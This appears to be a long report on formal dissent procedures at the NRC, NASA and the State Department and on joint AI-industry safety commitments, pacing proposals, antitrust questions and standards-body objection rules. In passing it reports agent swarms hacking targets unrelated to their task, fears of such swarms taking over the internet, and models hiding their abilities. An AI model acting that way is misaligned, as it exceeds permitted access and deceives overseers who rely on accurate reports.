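Other experiments had similar results. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or were split. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), 135 three-person groups chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and they had to pool it to see which candidate was best. Groups that began by agreeing on a weaker candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement found the best one more often, even when nobody had favoured that candidate at the start, so dissent can improve a decision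 even when the dissenter is wrong.

Assigned dissent still has some value. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared assigning a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counter-plan. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer.

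These experiments suggest that appointing a sceptic for each launch is unlikely to achieve much if the company ignores the engineer who actually objects. But the participants risked nothing by disagreeing, and they heard the dissent before their group had decided. In a real organisation, an objector may have to work for years with the people she has contradicted, and many formal procedures begin only after managers have committed to a decision.

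### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Staff who disagree with a draft can use its non-concurrence process, and those who disagree with an established position can submit a differing professional opinion (DPO). Under the directive that the NRC (2023) issued for the DPO programme, a case had five steps:

1. **Submission.** After talking to her managers, an employee or contractor filled in a form. She described the position she disputed, its importance for safety and the likely consequences if the agency did not adopt her view. She could also suggest members for the review panel.
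2. **Screening.** A programme manager checked within ten business days that the dispute belonged in the programme, and could try to broker a quick settlement.
3. **Panel review.** A panel, normally of three, included someone from her list if she had supplied one. Its chair usually came from outside the office handling the case. The panel agreed a written summary of the issues with her, investigated, and aimed to report within 75 business days.
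4. **Decision.** The head of the office that had produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally made the decision and gave written reasons. He did not have to follow the panel.
5. **Appeal.** An employee, but not a contractor, could appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

The agreed summary is valuable because it makes it harder for managers to answer an easier question than the one the objector asked. The procedure's weak point is that the person who makes the decision usually runs the office being challenged. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, also points out in *NRC's Decision Making* that an objector who nominates one of the panel's three members can never have a sympathetic majority. But a panel mostly chosen by the objector would hardly be impartial either, so the better remedy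 would be to have someone else make the decision.

The procedure was slow. The NRC aimed to settle a DPO within 135 business days (more than six months) and an appeal within another 77. In one case, an employee challenged the process for closing a long-running safety issue. The NRC accepted the submission on 6 October 2008, the day it arrived. The panel reported in March 2009, the NRC issued its decision on 27 May, and an appeal followed. During a case, the objector still had to carry out any tasks the disputed decision gave her.

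In a 2025 report to Congress, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission disclosed that staff had submitted 63 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2008 and appealed the decisions on 25 of them. Only one appeal changed the outcome. This is the clearest figure available on whether formal dissent changes decisions, but it covers only staff who lost at first and then appealed. Those who submitted the other 38 DPOs may have won, accepted the reasons they received or given up. The possibility of an appeal may also have made the first decision-makers more careful.

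The internal review *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the DPO and non-concurrence processes from surveys, interviews and written comments. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not be used to test the other concerns. Harrison also warned against judging the programme by the number of submissions, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

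### What happened to NRC objectors

In a survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who had formally objected, three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Some 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they objected, and 25% reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

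So few people use these procedures that the percentages must come from a small group, and an employee who lost an argument may blame the dispute for a bad review she would have received anyway. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several claims of poor reviews after an objection. A later, wider study by the NRC's enforcement office, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal. The office also found that the perception of reprisal might stop people speaking up, and argued that a mistaken belief could do as much damage as a true one once it became workplace lore.

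According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, surveys found that only 15% of NRC staff were willing to raise a safety concern through the DPO programme, and 53% said their colleagues would not use non-concurrence. The NRC had banned reprisals and told managers not to count an objection against anyone in appraisals. On this evidence, a written ban is not enough to make staff trust a procedure.

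### The 2026 overhaul

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for resolving a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on the importance of the issue. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that the two formal processes together received about ten cases a year or fewer, and that the agency's head of operations thought many were not very significant for safety. Reviewers now work on a case full-time instead of adding it to their normal duties, which by itself should save a lot of time without making the review less thorough.

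Other changes disadvantage objectors. The agency abolished the appeal, which a review panel had recommended adding in a report to the NRC (2002), arguing that a single successful appeal did not justify the resources. Whether that is right depends on what the one case was about, because preventing one serious accident would justify hearing 25 appeals. Staff also now use a screening tool to rate each issue as low, medium or high in significance, and the agency closes low-rated issues without further action. This makes sense for trivial complaints, but objectors and their managers often disagree about how significant a danger is, so a low rating may end the dispute before anyone has examined it.

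### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage, but managers declined to obtain them. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

The engineers had plenty of voice, in Hirschman's sense, but no named recipient had a duty to respond to their objections. A NASA case study (2013) lists emails that managers never answered, vague requests, and heated arguments that led to no action. Nobody was sure which group was responsible for the question. The case study discusses whether the engineers should have submitted a "chit", a formal request that would have forced an official reply.

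The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the shuttle programme's managers and engineers had been overconfident and often bureaucratic. It called for a technical authority, independent of the programme, to control technical requirements and any waivers of them. Managers under pressure to launch could not then waive a safety requirement for their own project.

NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), they also guide objections through the "Formal Dissent" process, which was called "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020. An employee first discusses and documents the disagreement. If she thinks the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough to justify a review, she can ask higher management for one. The dispute can go up one level at a time to the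 Administrator, who heads the agency. Under the older rules in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, she had to ask specifically for NASA to record and resolve her dissent, which distinguished a formal objection from an ordinary difference of opinion.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* says that many dissents led to safety improvements, but gives no count. NASA does not appear to have published how many people use the process, how often they succeed or how their careers fare. When the NRC compared its programme with others, it found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration measured theirs only with survey questions. With so little data on results, the case for NASA's design rests mostly on how clearly it addresses the failures that preceded the Columbia accident.

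### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970, fifty junior US diplomats signed a letter protesting the invasion of Cambodia. President Nixon wanted to fire them, but the State Department resisted and they kept their jobs, according to *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, from the diplomats' professional association, AFSA. The department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, partly to keep such protests out of the press.

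A State Department employee who cannot resolve a policy disagreement through ordinary means can send a confidential message to Washington through the department's dissent channel. The director of the policy planning staff manages the channel and brings messages to the Secretary of State and other senior officials, who must respond. No independent panel examines the argument. The department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) made it a disciplinary offence to retaliate against users or to reveal a message or its author to unauthorised staff.

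The channel received more than 250 messages in its first three decades, according to AFSA's magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (2011). About 50 of the first 200 concerned general topics such as housing allowances. Use peaked in 1977 at between 28 and 33 messages, depending on the count, and fell to two in 2000. In *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Alicia Patterson Foundation), the journalist Kai Bird attributed the peak to an atmosphere under President Carter that encouraged dissent, or at least did not stigmatise it. Under President Reagan the number fell to five in 1982, and many officers told Bird they were afraid to use the channel. The rules had not changed between the two presidents, so the fall suggests that staff pay more attention to how they expect their leaders to react than to written protections.

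Bird concluded that the channel did not change policy, but the Foreign Service Journal (2023) argues that some strong dissents influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. That is plausible but hard to test, because most messages remain secret and officials rarely explain what changed their minds.

Diplomats have also used the channel for something closer to a petition. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) complained that messages with as many as 1,000 signatures had leaked, some before the department received them, and had become political statements. Confidentiality lets an official change course without embarrassment, but people who also want public pressure, which a lone diplomat cannot bring, are likely to lose that confidentiality.

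### Better decisions, staff who stay, and a record

There is fairly good laboratory evidence that sincere dissent improves decisions, but only weak evidence that formal procedures do. The NRC's record of a single successful appeal is discouraging, and neither NASA nor the State Department can show how often a dissent changed an outcome. Some of the benefit may go unrecorded. A manager who knows that an employee can demand a panel has a reason to settle the matter informally, and Harrison noted that nobody can count the disagreements NRC staff resolve that way.

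Evidence that these procedures keep staff from leaving is weaker still. The schism research on the Church of England suggests that people who feel heard are less inclined to leave, but a procedure does not guarantee that feeling. One third of the NRC objectors in the 2014 survey said the agency had fully considered their views. None of the three organisations appears to have compared resignations among people who used its procedure with those among people who argued informally. Senior NRC managers told Harrison that they would keep the agency's processes even if these never changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable justification for having a procedure, but it does not show that the procedure keeps staff from leaving.

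The evidence best supports the third benefit, a record for later investigators. The NRC's 2008 case left a dated submission, panel report and decision, which the agency released in 2010 under freedom of information law. In a 2017 case, it published the file less than a month after the decision. Investigators can use such a file to see who knew of a danger and why they discounted it. Informal argument can leave a poor record, as the Columbia engineers' unanswered emails show. The messages the State Department declassified in 2018 are much less useful for holding anyone to account because they were decades old.

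### What does not carry over to AI companies

The NRC regulates nuclear plants but does not own them. When one of its engineers objects to a licensing decision, the agency's managers may resent the delay, but the plant's owner bears most of the cost. An AI company would bear that cost itself, and the members of an internal panel might own shares whose value depends on the launch. NASA is a closer comparison because it builds and flies its own spacecraft under schedule pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer an employee with a concern a reviewer outside the launch team who, like NASA's technical authorities, can refuse to waive a requirement.

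A panel also needs a standard to judge against. NRC reviewers can check whether a plant complies with detailed regulations, and engineers can test whether foam damages a wing. AI researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is hiding its abilities, or on how much risk is acceptable, so a panel at an AI company could often conclude only that two groups of experts disagree. It could still agree with the objector on what the question is, identify the evidence that would settle it, and explain in writing why the company was going ahead without that evidence.

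Government staff also have more protection. An NRC employee can take a safety concern to an inspector general, to Congress, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. Many NRC objectors reported retaliation even with these protections, and most American technology workers have no comparable job security. Outsiders can also use freedom of information law to obtain an agency's files, whereas a private company's files may stay closed unless a regulator or court demands them.

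Delay is another obstacle. A company that releases several models a year could not wait 135 business days for an answer about each one. The NRC's new limit of 21 business days is more realistic, but it would still be too long for the engineer with the skipped test unless her objection suspended the launch.

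## Commitments made jointly by several companies

Many disputes inside AI companies are about what rivals will do. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because other developers would have carried on, and Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought no company in a race could act responsibly. A committee or reporting channel inside one company can't settle such an objection, because the company does not control its competitors. A joint promise by several companies could address it, but no one company has authority over the text, and it is unclear who can change it or who must act when a signatory stops keeping it.

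### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This formally committed most of the industry to pausing under those conditions, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, so it could keep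 the promise by setting its thresholds high.

Most of the large American developers met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit or as it opened. xAI released only a draft, which it finished in August 2025. Mistral and Zhipu published no framework in time. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, and both companies remained signatories.

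The Seoul text has no procedure for amending the promises, expelling a member or withdrawing, but it allows each company to change how it meets the promises as the science develops, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic arguably followed this clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, because it gave its reasons publicly. It is harder to say whether Anthropic still keeps the joint promise not to build a model whose risks it cannot contain, and the signatories never appointed anyone to decide that.

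### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul commitments.

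The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord. Besides the external auditor and the board committee, the accord requires an internal team to check whether the company's controls work and fix any faults. The controls must monitor models during training and use, cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems.

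Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord has no danger thresholds and no promise to stop, so a company could comply fully while training models as fast as it liked. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord also leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Mark Zuckerberg praised the accord even though he opposes a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that a joint text has to be mild enough to be signed by the most reluctant company the others want to include.

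At first the accord had no means of review. AP reported that Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". In October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

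The companies will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the end of January to review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

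These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. In October, Meta could have replied that it was still looking. The meeting is also the only public example of how the accord develops. Officials and company representatives negotiated, and the White House posted the result on X. Neither side has published a rule about who must agree to a change, and employees and auditors have no stated right to comment on one. The arrangement depends heavily on the administration staying interested, because the companies have named nobody else to check that they meet the dates.

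### Why each company fears slowing alone

A simple game shows why companies want joint promises but have trouble keeping them. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company's best outcome is for both to slow down, because they avoid a catastrophe and neither falls behind. Its worst outcome is to slow down alone, because it falls behind and the danger remains. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither company gains by changing course alone.

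A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If that probability is p, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing is better only if p is above one half. If racing while B slows were worth 3.5 instead of 3, p would have to exceed two thirds. If it were worth 4 or more, A could never do better by slowing, even if it were certain that B would slow too.

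*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a more detailed model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which also accounts for the gap between the two sides and the harm from losing control. The table above corresponds to the case they call "Trust", in which both sides prefer to pause but fear that the other will exploit them. In another case, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. A large prize for the winner shrinks the range of cases in which an agreement makes sense more than any other factor does. Political leaders who say that whoever wins at AI wins everything therefore make a deal harder.

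Companies use this reasoning in two ways. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing, so it has a reason to drop a promise to pause even if B doesn't. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026. But both companies would rather get 4 by slowing together than 2 by racing, so A also has a reason to seek a joint promise, as Anthropic did in September. The two positions are consistent, but each company's decision to race confirms the other's fear.

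A company could also call for a joint slowdown because it expects never to have to carry one out. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. In June the blogger had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A company's statements alone cannot show whether it prefers a joint slowdown to winning. Better evidence would be if it let outsiders check its conduct, or made some sacrifice before its rivals did.

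### Amodei's September plan

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

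He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two for studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
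2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step helps the other two because it can raise p: a company is more likely to trust a rival's promise if somebody independent can see whether the rival is keeping it. In arms control, for example, the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them, according to the New Indian Express column. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, so a limit on the speed of AI development would need inspectors inside the companies.

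Early experience with such inspectors is mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes what the companies have done but thinks they are giving inspectors less access than they promised in order to protect their intellectual property.

Rivals replied within hours. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. None of them had named a speed, a date or a penalty. They agreed on a general direction, which is much easier than agreeing on a limit that would hold back a particular model.

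### The six-week delay and Pachocki's common limits

On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

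Amodei set out five principles for a law that would bind every frontier developer: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. Pacing would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match. According to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic waits now.

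Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But no rival has to wait with Anthropic, so six weeks may matter a lot to a company's competitive position and much less to when the industry reaches a dangerous level. The best argument for joint limits is that a company that slows down alone takes on most of the disadvantage and may delay the industry very little.

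Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The post adds that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in a 26 October filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The filing makes the delay more likely to be real, but it also means the essay contained less news than the headlines suggested.

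The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. On balance, the delay is modest evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage before its rivals do, but it does not show that the company would accept one large enough to lose its lead.

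Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, also proposed common limits for the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He had endorsed voluntary slowdowns and binding rules before Amodei's first essay appeared, so he was not simply following a rival's lead. His position matters because a joint limit needs advocates inside each company who understand what it would restrict. But his proposal does not commit OpenAI's chief executive, who makes the final decisions on releases under the company's framework.

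### The subscribers' lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. It clearly permits a company to slow down on its own, which is the choice each company fears most. Several companies may also slow down at the same time if they have not agreed to, but an agreement to slow down together, which they say they want, carries legal risk.

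On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the essay and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They also cite the July staff petition as an early sign of coordination. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

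The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that it is dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between the world's most powerful companies.

The claim that an agreement already exists looks weak on the public evidence. Musk's three words don't specify a limit, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Internal messages could change that assessment if the court allows the plaintiffs to obtain them. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, though, because it gives company lawyers a reason to keep researchers from discussing release plans with rivals. The White House accord may add to the risk because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could raise separate antitrust concerns,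 according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Whether companies need an antitrust waiver

Amodei had expected the problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He said officials would not need to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

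Altman and Amodei may have had different work in mind. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in the companies' safety, and companies can hire evaluators, publish risk reports and share technical warnings without agreeing on how fast to build. Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei wanted rivals to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such discussions are much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

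Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use them to keep out competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

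Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials thought companies could already cooperate legitimately on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. But that statement concerned technical details such as attack signatures, and according to the article, it does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

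In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. One position that *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to them was that companies need no exemption, because existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The Chamber also asked whether companies need clearer guidance from regulators. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), regulators have an opportunity to provide it because they are revising their general advice on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

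Guidance would help least with an agreement on pace, the case Amodei cares about. A regulator can explain what it does not intend to challenge, and the Justice Department can review a specific plan at a company's request. Neither prevents private parties, such as the September plaintiffs, from suing. Companies that want reliable protection for such an agreement would need an exemption from Congress, and Hawley's reaction suggests that would be hard to get.

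A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei gave this as his reason for preferring regulation, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The article countered that such rules would burden newcomers and protect established companies such as Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likewise noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

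The strength of this objection depends on how the rule is designed. A costly audit that every developer must pass would burden small companies most. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would hold back the leading company first and give others time to catch up, so Anthropic would have more to lose from it than most of its rivals.

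## How standards bodies deal with members who object

The White House accord has no published rule about who may object to a change in its text or who must respond to an objection. Standards bodies have had such rules for decades, because competing companies and rival governments have to agree on a single document. The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has written standards on topics such as managing AI systems within organisations.

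### Consensus at ISO and IEC

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies. Companies, universities and campaign groups take part through experts those bodies nominate, or as liaison organisations, which have no vote. On each committee, some countries are participating members, which commit to active work, and others only observe.

The current *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which apply to both organisations, set a more specific test of consensus than usual. Sustained opposition counts against consensus only if it comes from an "important part of the concerned interests", and the committee must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

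The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as "sustained" opposition. Members must have expressed it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the affected interests must maintain it, and it must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants. The leaders judge case by case which interests are affected and how important each is. If they find the opposition too narrow, they record it and proceed. If it qualifies, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may proceed if they fail, because the directives give objectors a right to be heard but no veto.

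A standard normally passes through six stages, and the objector's options narrow as it advances.

| Stage | What happens | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote, usually over 12 weeks, on whether to start the project | Vote against, with a written justification |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | Argue within the group |
| Committee | Countries comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the committee revises the draft until the chair finds consensus | Submit comments, which the committee must answer |
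| Enquiry | Countries vote over 12 weeks | Vote against, with technical reasons |
| Approval | Countries vote over six weeks on a final text | Vote against, with technical reasons |
| Publication | ISO or IEC publishes the standard | Raise the point at the next review |

The duty to answer comments is stronger than anything in the published safety policies of OpenAI or Anthropic. At the enquiry stage, the committee's secretariat has 12 weeks to report the result and its observations on every comment. If two participating members disagree with the chair's decision on how to proceed, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. The committee can still reject a comment, but the objector gets the answer in writing and other countries can read it.

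### A worked count of votes

To pass the enquiry stage, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

Suppose 30 participating members respond, with 18 in favour, eight against and four abstaining. Seven other countries also vote, six in favour and one against. The draft passes the first test, because 18 of the 26 participating members that did not abstain (69%) are in favour, but it fails the second, because nine of the 33 votes from all countries (27%) are against.

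If one of the eight participating members that voted against the draft gave no technical comments, its vote is not counted. The draft then has 18 of 25 votes in favor on the first test, or 72%, and eight of 32 votes against on the second, exactly a quarter. It passes, so a country can help a text it opposes by not explaining its objection.

When only participating members vote, the second test is harder to pass because three-quarters of them must approve. A country that would approve the text only if it were changed must vote against it and say what is wrong, so the committee knows what might win that country's support.

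A failed draft can go back for another vote or another round of comments, or the committee can cancel it. The same thresholds apply at the approval stage, but technical changes are no longer possible, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review.

### Who can appeal

A country has eight weeks to appeal against a decision. An appeal against SC 42 goes first to its parent committee, JTC 1, then to the level that manages technical work across ISO and IEC, and then to the council level, whose decision is final. The country may argue that the committee broke its rules, or that its decision harms trade, safety, health or the environment. If the appeal concerns a draft, the country must also raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. An appeal can delay publication, but drafting and voting continue in the meantime.

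These rights belong to countries, so an engineer who thinks a testing requirement is dangerously weak must first persuade her own national body. If it disagrees, she cannot appeal. She also has trouble seeking support outside the committee, because journalists may not attend meetings, participants may not comment publicly on what others said there, and only the leaders may speak publicly about the consensus, at official press events. As a result, the people the standard is meant to protect usually cannot see who objected or how the committee replied, although committee members can.

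### Objections at the IETF and the W3C

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no national members and does not decide by voting. Participants speak as individuals, and a working group's chair looks for "rough consensus". In a 2014 guide, RFC 7282, Pete Resnick explained that the chair should check whether the group has dealt with each objection rather than count the people who hold it. The group can deal with an objection by changing the text, or by considering the problem and explaining why it is acceptable.

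Resnick concludes that a group might not have rough consensus even with a hundred people in favour and five against, if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. It might have rough consensus with only five in favour, if the hundred against only repeat a point the group has already answered. A company therefore gains little by sending fifty employees to a meeting. But the chair has a lot of power, because the chair decides when an answer is good enough. Any participant who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal through three higher levels, a right that an individual expert at ISO lacks.

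The method suits questions that have a technical answer. In early 2025 the IETF set up a group on AI preferences to design a standard signal that websites could use to say whether AI developers may use their content. The group missed its target of finishing its main documents by that August. Engineers can test whether software reads a signal correctly, but no test can settle whether a publisher should be able to refuse AI training and still appear in search results, because publishers and AI companies want different things. A chair can confirm that the group has heard both sides of such a dispute, but explaining the decision is unlikely to satisfy the side that loses.

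At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains standards for web pages, objectors can file a Formal Objection. Until 2023, the consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee, or staff acting for him, ruled on these objections. A council now rules on them, consisting of the chief executive and the members of two elected or partly elected bodies. The council publishes its reasons, and council members who disagree can attach a minority opinion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, has no duty to record minority opinions.

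A 2017 dispute at the W3C shows how far a formal procedure can hold an organisation together. The W3C was adopting a standard for playing copy-protected video in web browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted members to promise not to sue security researchers who studied the protection. Berners-Lee overruled the objections, but the EFF secured a vote of the whole membership, which approved the standard by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. Having used every step available, the EFF resigned the same day. No other member left with it, and the members who had voted with it did not set up a rival body.

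### Why Europe's AI standards fell behind

The hardest current test of these rules is in Europe. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write AI standards. Its work includes the harmonised standards meant to support the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement.

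Those rules were due to apply from August 2026. In slides for the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of that year, leaving companies little or no time to use them. They explained that the standards were the first of their kind, consensus took time to build, and many of the experts were new to drafting. The committee had also grown large, with more than 300 experts from 24 countries attending its meeting in Stavanger in May 2025 and over 1,000 more working in the national committees behind them, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

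JTC 21 could not simply adopt an international standard. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had examined the ISO/IEC standard on AI management and found it unsuitable for the act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard and the act used "risk" in different senses. JTC 21 had itself turned down a proposal to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat for the newsletter, which is the fullest public record of the committee's work.

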